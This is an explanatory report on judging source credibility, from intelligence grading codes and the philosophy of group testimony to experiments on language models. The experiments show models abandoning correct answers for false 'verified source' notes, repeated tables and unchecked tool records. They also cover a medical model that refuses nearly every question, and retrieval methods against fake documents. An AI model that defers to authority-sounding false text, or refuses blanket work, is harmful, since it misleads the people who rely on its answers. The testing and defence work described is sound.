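Experiments suggest that people have trouble keeping the two grades apart. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that most of the codes people assign are matching pairs, such as A1, B2 or C3. People also interpret the codes inconsistently. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains were given reports with different codes and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They separately estimated how likely an attack was for each code. Their choices contradicted those estimates in about a third of cases.

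Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw only codes that graded the source's reliability and the information's credibility. For each code, they rated the information from 0 to 100 on qualities such as likely accuracy and trustworthiness. Both grades affected the ratings. The analysts judged information coded E1 (from an unreliable source but confirmed by others) to be slightly more accurate than information coded A5 (from a reliable source but improbable). Members of the public rated neither clearly higher.

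When asked how trustworthy the information was, both groups rated A5 higher. The question was about the information, not the source, but the word "trustworthy" was enough to make people give the source more weight. The information's grade also made less difference when the source was poor, so people partly ignored good evidence because of who supplied it.

In an earlier experiment, Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) found that analysts gave less stable answers when the two grades conflicted. Kelly and colleagues, who scored stability differently, found instead that analysts' answers were least stable when the grades agreed. So it's reasonably clear that a source's reputation affects how people judge its information, but much less clear that conflicting grades make those judgments less stable.

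### Who speaks for an institution

Before judging a source, a reader has to decide who the source is. An agency has no mind beyond those of its staff, and its press officer and scientists may disagree. Philosophers discuss this problem as group testimony.

In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Jennifer Lackey distinguishes what a group asserts from what it believes. A group can assert something through a spokesperson with the authority to speak for it on that subject, even if none of its members believes the statement. On her account, a group believes something only if a significant share of its operative members, those whose views count in its decisions, believe it and their reasons fit together. A group can therefore lie, as tobacco companies did when they denied risks that their own people knew about.

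On this view, CDC asserted the text on its autism page, because officials with authority over the website published it. Whether CDC believes the text depends on who its operative members are. It probably doesn't if they are the scientists who study vaccines, but perhaps it does if they are the political leaders who can overrule those scientists. Lackey's definition doesn't determine which group counts, but a reader who wants to know about autism has a practical reason to prefer the scientists, because they examined the evidence.

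In earlier work, Lackey also argued that a statement can pass on knowledge even if the speaker doesn't believe it. Her example is a teacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately, so the pupils learn something true. The speaker's sincerity matters less than whether the process behind the statement reliably produces true statements. The reverse can happen at an agency, where the staff may be well informed but the web page is false.

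Miranda Fricker's *Group Testimony?* (2012) argues that a group can be a good informant in its own right if its members have jointly committed themselves to being trustworthy about the question. This explains why people trust an agency whose scientists they have never heard of. It also suggests that they lose their usual reason to trust a statement when someone issues it in the agency's name but skips the procedures by which its members honour that commitment.

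Neither account makes the experts right by definition. A committee may publish a compromise that no member fully believes, and that compromise may still be more accurate than any member's own view. Elected leaders have a legitimate claim to speak for an agency on policy, including how much risk to accept, because voters can remove them, but this gives them no special knowledge of how large the risk is.

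### Choosing between experts

If the spokesperson and the scientists disagree, or two professional bodies do, a layperson can't simply defer to expertise. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between experts who disagree.

The first is the arguments themselves. A novice may not understand the technical details but can notice whether one side answers the other's objections. This helps somewhat with the CDC's autism page, which doesn't address the objection that no study could rule out every possible link. But a skilled debater can look convincing while being wrong.

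A novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman argues that extra supporters add evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false, so a disciple who repeats whatever the leader says adds none. The philosopher David Coady objects that the number of such followers can still matter, because they may have had good reasons for choosing that leader.

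Goldman's third kind of evidence is how other experts assess the rivals' competence, for example through degrees and appointments. Political control can make this evidence unreliable, because an official who appoints a panel also gives its members a credential. Raymond reports that Judge Murphy concluded Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people for ACIP. The judge isn't an expert on vaccines, but the law required him to examine whether the panel was balanced.

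Interests and biases come fourth, and both sides of the vaccine dispute have some. Kennedy campaigned against vaccines for years before he took office, and the AAP has donors and members. This is a reason to look at the other evidence, but it doesn't make the two sides equally reliable.

The last test, which Goldman considers especially promising, is each expert's track record. Novices who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day an astronomer named. The vaccine debate has produced at least one test of this kind, which a parent can judge without training in toxicology. If thimerosal had been a major cause of autism, diagnoses should have fallen among children born after manufacturers removed it from nearly all childhood vaccines. Schechter and Grether reported in 2008 that diagnoses in California had continued to rise.

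### What a biased institution will not falsify

Goldman's tests compare experts' overall reliability, but a biased source may still be reliable about particular kinds of statement. Scott Alexander makes this argument in Astral Codex Ten with the example of a liberal who distrusts Fox News, a conservative US television channel. If Fox shows live footage of a mass shooting at a stadium, the liberal should believe it. Fox may choose and frame stories to suit its politics, but inventing a shooting would cause a far greater scandal. Alexander calls this attitude bounded distrust, and it requires knowing which kinds of distortion a source will and won't engage in.

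He applies the same reasoning to scientists. He thinks academics sometimes obstruct research whose conclusions they dislike, but rarely sign a specific statement they know to be false. He points out that criminologists have issued no petition saying that immigrants in Sweden commit no more crime than natives. But climate scientists have publicly and almost unanimously affirmed that humans are warming the planet, which he takes as good evidence that it's true.

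CDC's autism page partly fits this pattern. It says that studies have not ruled out a causal link between vaccines and autism, but not that vaccines cause autism. Leaders who wanted to blame vaccines would presumably have published the stronger claim if they had good evidence for it, so its absence suggests that they did not. Alexander compares this kind of inference to that of Soviet citizens, who understood that people would starve when the government reported a "good" harvest instead of a "glorious" one. The footnotes and headings of a politicised page may deserve similarly close reading.

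Argentina is a harder case because its statistics institute published a specific, checkable and false inflation figure every month for years. Many people would have thought no statistics office would do that. Anyone who had learned before 2007 which official claims to trust would have trusted the figure for too long.

Critics of the essay similarly argue that in the United States the rules weakened during the pandemic, as institutions found that they faced few consequences for breaking them, so anyone relying on the old rules will be fooled. An institution may also decide that one falsehood is worth its reputation if the stakes are high enough. Another objection is that the theory is hard to refute, because its defenders can describe any flat falsehood as an honest mistake. And a listener who can't judge whether a source would lie about something has to trust someone else's assurance that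 it wouldn't, and that person could share the source's bias.

Alexander concedes that reading the rules is a difficult skill, and that for people who lack it, distrusting everything may be safer than believing everything. Reading the rules is most useful when it rests on records, such as a list of the kinds of statement an agency has and hasn't falsified, rather than on intuition. The list would need regular updating, since new leadership can change what the agency is willing to publish.

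### Source rules at Wikipedia and the National Academy of Medicine

Wikipedia's editors have written some of the most detailed public rules for choosing sources. Under their general guideline, editors should judge whether a source is reliable for the particular statement it supports. They also keep a list of publishers whose reliability they have often debated, with ratings from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". Sometimes they rate a publisher differently by subject. For example, they rate Fox News's coverage of politics and science separately from its other reporting.

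Government ownership is a concern on the list, but it doesn't decide a source's rating. Editors have deprecated RT, a Russian state broadcaster, for publishing false information, but they rate Voice of America, which the US government owns, as generally reliable. These ratings can go out of date when a government tightens its control.

A stricter guideline applies to medicine. Its preferred sources are systematic reviews, textbooks and the guidelines of national or international expert bodies, and it has listed CDC among the major bodies whose statements can be valuable. Under the guideline, a formal scientific report from such a body can equal the best reviews, but a web page for the public generally carries less authority than the medical literature behind it. An editor could therefore reject CDC's autism page in favour of the reviews without any special rule against CDC. But an editor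 who remembers only the list of names could cite the same guideline to defend the page.

The National Academy of Medicine, a private body that advises the US government and the public, published a discussion paper in 2021 called *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*. It sets out three principles: sources should be consistent with the best available science, limit the influence of conflicts of interest, and disclose their limitations and errors. YouTube has used these principles to decide which health channels to label and promote.

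Checking millions of channels against such principles would be slow, so the paper also describes groups that a platform can recognise by type, because some outside process already holds them to account. These include government bodies, accredited health organisations and academic journals. CDC's autism page shows how the two ways of judging a source can conflict. The agency qualifies by type, yet the page still cited a study months after the study's publisher had retracted it, which is hard to reconcile with the principles on science and on errors. A platform that checks only the type of organisation would still promote the page.

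## How language models respond to claims labelled as authoritative

A language model's answer can change when the same claim is attributed to a different source. Researchers have measured this mainly with invented facts and quiz questions, because these let them change only the named source.

### Conflicts between invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Both versions were equally plausible, and there was no right answer that a model could have learned in training.

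Each model saw the two descriptions as tables and chose between two answers, A and B. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person. They measured the effect of the labels as:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

If the probability that the model gives to answer A rises from 50% to 65% when a civil registry supports A and a social media user supports B, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, since models tend to favour an answer because of its position.

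Overall, the models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual, and all 13 favoured a table with any source over one without. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

This order makes sense for a date of birth, which a civil registry exists to record. When two answers are otherwise equally likely, a model should choose the one from the better source, even if that source is only slightly better. The experiment therefore shows how models choose between such answers, but not whether they would side with an agency when strong evidence contradicts it.

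Models seldom treated the conflict as a reason not to answer. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it less than half the probability, and some less than 1%.

Asking a model which sources are more credible is also an unreliable way to predict its answers. The researchers asked each model which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with its answers when sources conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one kind of source as more credible but had favoured the other.

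### When a weaker source repeats itself

Repetition reversed the models' preference for government sources. When Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from different social media users, every model favoured the users' answer, with an average shift of 34 points. Further variations showed that the number of users was not the main cause, though two independent witnesses might deserve more weight than one. The shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government, when one table carried both users' names. It was 30 points when the same user's table appeared twice, although the second copy added no evidence.

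A search that returns an agency's page and five articles quoting it could have the same effect in the agency's favour. The experiment didn't test this, but if repetition itself sways the models, copies of a politically imposed claim should also make it more persuasive.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers then trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to correct the problem. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy to match the teacher's probabilities, including when one table appeared twice. In simplified form, training minimised:

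0.2 × (difference from the teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from the teacher when a table is repeated)

In both terms, the teacher saw the tables without repetition. The training used newspapers and private persons as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. The researchers also told the trained model to consider credibility. When an unattributed table conflicted with a government one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a reduction of 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. When a government table conflicted with a social media one, the effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

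The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well here. On the web, copies of a claim differ in wording and may include independent checks, so deleting them is harder and sometimes wrong. Nobody knows yet whether the training would work there. The training also preserves whatever preferences the model started with, including an undeserved one for a politicised agency. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but note that outside interests can capture institutions, and they don't propose that models should follow their order.

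### Correct answers that a "verified" source overturned

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a label overrides something a model already knows, which can't be tested with invented facts. They used three versions of trivia questions: one with no source note, one with a note in which a "verified source" endorsed the correct answer, and one with the same note endorsing a wrong answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without a note switched to the wrong answer.

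| Model | Wrong answers without a note | Wrong answers with a false note | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 50.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 71.9% | 65.4% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

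In seven of the eight models, a one-sentence false note overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers. How often a model gets trivia wrong doesn't explain the differences between models, though a model that is often wrong has good reason to accept help. Grok-4.20 was wrong only 9% of the time on its own, yet it followed the false note more often than any other model.

Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never followed such notes. The scoring program couldn't interpret about 23% of its responses, far more than for the other models, so its result covers fewer questions. But Kumar and Chopra regard it as a real exception, and its result shows that a capable model need not follow the notes.

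The wording of the note also mattered. All five open-weight models changed the fewest answers when the note was phrased as a hedged suggestion and the most when it was attributed to a "verified" source. Every note gave the same wrong answer, so the difference came from how authoritative the note sounded.

Developers already train models to avoid sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user claims. To test whether this training also protects against false sources, Kumar and Chopra had a user who claimed to be an expert give the same wrong answers as the verified source. The user raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by less than 1 point, while the source raised it by 80 points. The source raised GPT-5.4's rate by 35 points, while the user lowered it slightly. The difference was much smaller in Qwen3.5, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

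Measurements inside the open-weight models also suggest that agreeing with sources and agreeing with users are partly separate tendencies. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that accompanied each kind of note and suppressed them one at a time. In three models, suppressing the source pattern reduced agreement with a false source by 64 to 78 points, while suppressing the user pattern reduced it by 11 points at most. In OLMo-3.1, however, suppressing the source pattern also reduced agreement with a mistaken user by 37 points. Still, a developer who has tested only for sycophancy can't assume that a model won't agree with a false statement on an official page.

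Suppressing a related pattern for authority cut Qwen3.5's rate of following false sources from 43% to 5% but barely changed Gemma-4's. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models still benefited from correct sources, so a model altered this way may ignore accurate measles counts as well as a false claim about autism.

### When following a source is rational

Switching to a verified source's answer can be reasonable, because the model cannot detect that the researchers chose a false one. Whether it should switch depends on how reliable it is on that question compared with the source.

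Let *p* be the probability that the model's own answer is right and *r* the probability that the source's is. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the possible wrong answers, then when the two disagree:

odds that the source is right rather than the model = [*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*]

A model should follow a source that is more likely than the model to be right on the question. If a source is right 90% of the time, a model that is 60% sure of a conflicting answer should switch, because the odds favour the source by 6 to 1. If the model is 99% sure, it should keep its own answer, because the odds favour that answer by 11 to 1.

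Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested whether models use this kind of information. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. In some versions, the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a source that was supposedly right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. These are the shares of initially correct answers that each model abandoned for the source's:

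| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma comes closest to the formula's pattern, since it nearly ignored the poor source and often followed the good one. Qwen followed all three about equally, so the stated reliability seems to have made no difference. GPT-5.4 also followed them at similar rates, but much less often than Qwen. Its reluctance to switch looks like good judgement when the source is wrong, but it answered only 46% of the questions correctly without help, so it may also have rejected good advice. Ravikiran and Vohra did not record how confident the models were in each answer, so nobody can calculate how often they should have switched.

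When the prompt gave no percentage but said that a subject expert had chosen the wrong answer, the models abandoned 41.1% of their correct answers. When it said that most people had chosen the wrong answer, they abandoned 12.5%. The expert prompt had the stronger effect in every model, ranging from 17% in GPT-5.4 to 66% in Gemma. Models also switched more often on questions that were hard for the other models, where outside help should matter most.

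The same tendency raised accuracy when the expert was right. Accuracy across the four models was about 50% when an irrelevant sentence replaced the expert's answer, 85% with a correct expert and 30% with a wrong one. At these rates, an expert who is right more than about 36% of the time would improve the models' overall accuracy. The threshold may be higher in practice, because real experts' mistakes are probably more convincing than the randomly chosen wrong answers in this study, but most real experts would be well above it.

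A language model can answer more accurately if it follows official sources by default and makes exceptions only when it has good grounds. Suppose a model would answer 90 of 100 health questions correctly on its own, while an agency's pages are right about 98. If the model always follows the agency, it gets 98 right. If it follows the agency except on the two false pages, which it recognises and corrects, it gets all 100. But if general suspicion leads it to override the agency on ten questions, and it is right to do so only on those two, it gets 92, fewer than if it had always followed the agency.

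But both *r* and *p* vary by subject. Where leaders have imposed a claim, *r* may be far below the agency's average of 98%. On vaccines and autism, *p* is high because a model can draw on decades of studies.

The label has to be hard to misuse. Anyone can write "verified" in a note, so notes labelled that way may be much less reliable than sources that somebody has actually verified. A cdc.gov address is much harder to fake, but political leaders who control the agency can misuse its real website.

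### Records returned by tools

A model often receives information through a tool, such as a search engine or a database, in a different format from ordinary conversation. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) warns that a model may write an unchecked guess into its memory and retrieve it days later as a database record, which looks like evidence although nobody has confirmed it.

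Bronder, an independent researcher, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item. The model could name one of three codes or abstain. When a tool supplied a false code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials. When the false code appeared in a statement the model had supposedly made earlier in the conversation, it gave that code in none of 22 usable trials. A second run four days later showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with the model giving the tool's code in 7 of 24 trials and the code from the earlier statement in none of 24.

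In a third experiment, Bronder announced two records in advance, told the model to inspect both, and put one in a tool result and the other in plain text. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it came from the tool and in all 60 when it came from the text, so the tool format wasn't necessary. The announcement that a record was relevant may have mattered more, although the experiments also differed in other ways. A system that introduces retrieved pages as the material for an answer could have a similar effect, whoever wrote the pages.

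Nothing in these conversations contradicted the false record, so following it was less clearly a mistake than abandoning a correct trivia answer. But the model could have abstained, and a warning did little to make it abstain at the right times. In the first experiment, Bronder added a note to some records saying that their contents were unchecked. The model still gave the false code in 15 of 24 trials, and it used a correct record in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the added details. There were few trials and the note came with several other changes, but the results suggest that developers should test a warning label before relying on it.

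Independent checking worked much better. In a separate run, the model could look up the code with a tool that was always right. It did so in all 144 conversations and never gave a false answer. But no such tool exists for a disputed claim about vaccines. A model would have to check the CDC's page against studies, which is harder than looking up a code.

### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

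Medical tests come closer to the questions people ask. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution, they inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One false recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. The researchers also collected health myths from Reddit and used 300 short cases written by doctors.

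Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models accepted 32% of false claims overall, almost 47% of those in hospital notes and 9% of those in Reddit posts. Reuters puts the number of models at 20, while Mount Sinai mentions nine.

The gap between 47% and 9% can't all be due to the source, because the claims were different. Models have probably learned the corrections to common health myths from the many websites that debunk them, but few sites would have debunked an invented instruction about cold milk. Hospital notes also contain a lot of accurate detail around the false sentence, which may make the error harder to notice.

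Changing the wording of a claim gives better evidence. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that models accepted false claims more often when the prompt said that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. When the prompt said that many people supported them, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average. This resembles the difference between the expert and the majority in the multiple-choice test, although here popularity seems to have made the models less likely to accept a claim.

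The models also varied widely, with GPT-4o accepting 10.6% of the false claims and Gemma-3-4B more than 60%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything, so a low acceptance rate is a poor measure of judgement on its own.

### Agreement with official advice

Other researchers treat official advice as the correct answer. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared 35 models' responses with all 142 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force had published by May 2025. The task force is a panel of outside experts that grades screening tests, preventive medicines and counselling. In a typical question, a 70-year-old man who had smoked asked whether to have a scan for a swollen artery in the abdomen.

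In 2025, the best model agreed with the task force in 67% of cases and the worst in 45%. In 2026, with newer models included, the range was 50% to 88%. GPT-5.5 reached 96% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. An OpenAI model judged whether each answer matched, and the researchers counted only cases where two rounds of judging agreed.

Most mismatches came from hedging rather than contrary advice. The judging model classified 98% of answers in 2025 and 85% in 2026 as equivocating or telling the user to seek more information. Part of the hedging came from the prompt, in which users promised to treat the advice as hypothetical. Without that promise, the 2026 figure fell to 51%.

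Models agreed with the task force least often when it had found too little evidence to make a recommendation, matching that verdict only 28% of the time in 2025 and 41% in 2026. A model that has trouble saying plainly that the evidence is insufficient may also have trouble explaining that such a verdict is not a sign of harm. The Institute of Medicine reached a verdict of this kind in 2012 on autism and the whooping cough vaccine.

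Agreement with the task force measures accuracy only as long as the task force is right. Suppose all 100 recommendations in an answer key are sound, and political leaders then reverse six of them without new evidence. A model that keeps giving the original advice drops from 100% to 94%, while a less accurate model that copies the reversals still scores 100%.

The CDC's January 2026 decision to stop routinely recommending six of 17 childhood vaccines shows how this could happen. AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule* (2026) notes that the agency had no new data to support the cut. A health department spokesperson said in Axios' *Doctors offer rival childhood vaccine schedule to Trump administration's* (2026) that the shorter schedule still protected children and aligned American guidance with international norms.

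A model that kept recommending all 17 vaccines would have disagreed with CDC about six of them in February. After a judge blocked the new schedule in March, it would have disagreed only about the COVID-19 vaccine. Its score for agreement with CDC would have fallen and recovered because of a presidential memorandum and a court ruling, neither of which changed how well the vaccines work.

The answer key for a test of language models should depend on the question. It should use CDC's schedule for questions about what CDC recommends, and studies for questions about whether a vaccine works. Switching to the American Academy of Pediatrics' schedule would only replace one body's judgement with another's. The test should also record when and why any official answer changed.

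The task force made the recommendations used in this study before June 2025, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the health secretary can remove its members at will and review its recommendations before they take effect. The ruling doesn't make any existing recommendation less accurate, but anyone who repeats the test with later ones should check how the task force reached them. Johnson and Gaissmaier leave open whether the standard should be the task force, another authority or human clinicians.

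### From quiz questions to real agencies

Nobody appears to have published a test of how models handle official pages that changed for political reasons, at least for CDC's vaccine guidance. The existing experiments therefore support only a prediction about such pages. They don't show that CDC's autism page overturns 45% to 88% of models' correct answers about vaccines.

Models may be less swayed by CDC's page on vaccines and autism than by a false note about trivia. A trivia answer may rest on a few sentences in the training data, whereas the evidence on the MMR vaccine and autism appears in thousands of articles. A search would probably return pages that contradict CDC's. Models that reason at length before they answer might detect the conflict, but Ravikiran and Vohra switched this reasoning off where they could, and Schuster and colleagues did not test it.

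Other differences could make the real page more persuasive. It contains several paragraphs of argument and cites real studies, while the experiments mostly used a single sentence. Officials can also choose authoritative-sounding wording, which increased the effect of Kumar and Chopra's notes. For example, the health department uses the phrase "gold-standard science", but a critic quoted by KFF Health News said Kennedy's team had reversed its meaning. A model that treats such phrases as signs of quality would be relying on the department's description of its own work.

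The trivia tests could also miss the kind of error the page is most likely to cause, because they count a failure only when a model gives a specific wrong answer. A model that repeated CDC's literally true statement that studies have not ruled out a link would not fail, but it could still give a parent the wrong idea of the risk.

Researchers could test this with saved copies of the page from before and after November 2025. They could show a model each version under CDC's name, under the name of an unknown website and without a name, then ask what CDC's position is and whether vaccines cause autism. CDC's name should strongly affect the answer to the first question, but a model with access to the studies should answer the second nearly the same way in all three cases. The test should also include accurate CDC pages, such as measles counts, because otherwise a model that ignored everything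 from the agency would get a perfect score.

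## Scoring sources during retrieval and answer writing

Developers of RAG systems can give each source a reliability score. The score can determine which documents reach the model, appear as a label beside each document, change how much attention the model pays to it, or set how much it counts when the system chooses among several draft answers. Researchers have tested all of these uses, mostly to stop blogs and invented news articles from misleading a model. A government page that political leaders have rewritten is a harder case, because it comes from a source that usually deserves a high score.

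### Choosing which documents reach the model

A RAG system can rerank search results by reliability before it passes the top few to the model. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a simple formula:

new score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

Researchers testing a reranking method set reliability at 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a collection of 120 health documents, reranking raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. It was less effective against ten documents with false medical claims, whose share of the top five fell from 32% to 28%. The test had just ten questions, and the researchers chose the reliability values by judgement. They also point out that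 giving a false document a better source label can avoid the penalty.

A developer can ask a language model to rate each source instead of fixing the values in advance. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this on 120 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. A model saw only the pages' web addresses and rated each source's authority from 0 to 9. The same model then answered each question from the text of the one, three or five highest-rated pages.

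When the filter kept three pages, accuracy rose in all five models, from 51–58% without filtering to 64–75%. Choosing the three most relevant pages instead lowered accuracy in four of the five. The models could see the addresses even without filtering, but they made poor use of them until they had to rate the sources separately. The test set included both prominent and obscure websites by design, which probably made the filter more useful than it would be among ten official pages.

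Yao and colleagues also compared models' ratings of 10,000 websites with PageRank, Google's link-based measure of prominence, to check whether the models can recognise authority. The best rank correlation was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Showing the models text from the websites usually weakened the agreement. When Qwen3-32B rated ten websites at once, for example, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63. A developer who chose a rating method by its agreement with PageRank would therefore tend to choose one that ignores the pages' content.

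The filter doesn't use PageRank, and the models' ratings differ from PageRank most clearly for government domains. The models usually rated these domains 8 or 9, although the 378 in the test had an average PageRank of 5.7. Yao and colleagues consider the higher ratings correct, because a local government office may have few incoming links but still be the authority on its own business. That reasoning applies to questions about the office's own rules, but not to scientific questions.

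Models can also misjudge unfamiliar websites. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama-3.3 inferred from the name of a low-credibility website, Migration Center, that the site specialised in UK immigration.

### Labels in the prompt

Filtering can remove useful documents along with bad ones. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) kept all the documents and labelled each as high, medium or low credibility. Models at the time made little use of such labels, so the researchers trained them to use the labels with about 15,000 examples. Each example contained a question, labelled documents and an explanation of the correct answer that referred to the labels. GPT-3.5 was given the correct answers and wrote the explanations.

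In a quiz about recent news, three of every four documents were fake articles that supported a wrong answer. Llama-2-7B answered 17.9% of the questions correctly without credibility labels on the documents and 21.3% with them. Training it to use the labels raised its score to 44.2%, but training on similar examples without labels raised it to 32.9%, so only part of the gain came from learning to use credibility. The labels were also perfectly accurate, because the researchers knew which articles they had faked.

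Outside such a test, somebody has to decide which label each document deserves. Pan and colleagues combined relevance *R*, source reliability *S* and the document's age, with both *R* and *S* on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

credibility = the lower of *S* and [*R* − age ÷ threshold, rounding the division down], with a minimum of 1

They used the age penalty for questions about recent news, where an old article is often wrong. The penalty would work badly for the question about vaccines and autism. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at one year and a parent asks it in December 2026. Even with top marks for relevance and reliability, the large 2019 Danish study of the MMR vaccine would fall to 1 because it is seven years old. CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, which the agency last edited in July 2026, would keep a 3. A developer would need a different threshold for each kind of question,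 and perhaps none for studies that later research has not superseded.

### Changing the model's attention

As a language model writes, it uses many parallel units called attention heads to calculate how much weight to give each earlier piece of text. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the weight of less credible documents directly, without further training.

Their method first identifies the heads that matter. The researchers gave a model 100 questions, each with several documents, one of them false. For each head in turn, they set the attention to the false document to zero and measured how much less likely the model became to give the wrong answer. They then selected the heads with the largest effects. When the model answers a new question, the method multiplies those heads' attention to each document by its rescaled credibility:

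multiplier = (document's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

It then adjusts the weights so they add up to one again. The table shows the share of trivia questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly.

| Documents and method | With perfect scores | With scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four retrieved documents, no false one | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| The same four plus a false one, scores unused | 36.8% | 36.8% |
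| Scores written in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Low-scoring documents removed | Not tested | 57.7% |
| Attention changed | 64.4% | 62.2% |

Adding one false document cut the model's correct answers by almost half, and changing the model's attention restored nearly all of them. Putting the scores in the prompt was less effective, and Llama2-13B did slightly worse with them than without any scores. Changing attention requires access to a model's internal calculations, which a company using a commercial model through an ordinary online service generally doesn't have.

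The rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring document a multiplier of zero, even if its score is high. If a system retrieved a journal article with a score of 0.95 and two CDC pages with 0.90 each, the selected heads would ignore both CDC pages. Adding a blog with a score of 0.50 would raise the CDC pages' multiplier to 0.89, although nothing about them had changed. If the system retrieved only the two CDC pages, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the developer would need another rule.

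### Voting among draft answers

A system can also write a separate answer from each source and let the sources vote. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, did this without knowing in advance which sources were reliable. They used 200 questions to estimate reliability, in a process similar to truth-discovery algorithms:

1. For each question, a model writes an answer from each source's documents, or "I don't know" if they don't help. A checking program discards answers that the documents don't support.
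2. The system groups answers with the same meaning and chooses the group with the most votes. All sources have equal weight at first.
3. It calculates *w*, the share of each source's answers that matched the winners, and sets the source's new weight at *N* × *w* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources.
4. It repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

With nine sources, one that matched the winning answer 90% of the time would get a weight of 7.1, while one that matched it 10% of the time would get −0.1. For new questions, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has answers from four.

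In the hardest test, seven of the nine sources were right only 10% of the time. An unweighted vote answered 32.7% of the questions correctly and the weighted vote 55.8%, the same as when it used the sources' true reliability. But each unreliable source picked its wrong answers at random from nine possibilities, so these sources rarely agreed. Seven websites that copied the same false press release would agree every time, and the method would give them the highest weights.

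The researchers also estimated the reliability of real people by checking their claims against Google News results. For one politician, the estimate was 17.5%, and fact-checkers had rated 16.5% of the claims true. For an account that posted breaking news on X, the estimate was 66% and the true figure was 74%. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are harder because fewer sources cover them. They also warn that if a reliable source suddenly starts publishing many falsehoods, for example after someone hacks its account, their system would not detect the change until its next update. A political takeover of an agency's website would cause the same problem.

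### Conflicting evidence from news outlets

These experiments mostly used documents that the researchers had written or altered. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) introduced CONFACT, a dataset of real conflicts. Ge, Wu and colleagues took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, turned them into yes-or-no questions and retrieved the top ten Google results for each. For 611 claims, GPT-4 judged that some pages supported the claim and others contradicted it. Human reviewers confirmed the conflict for 287 of these.

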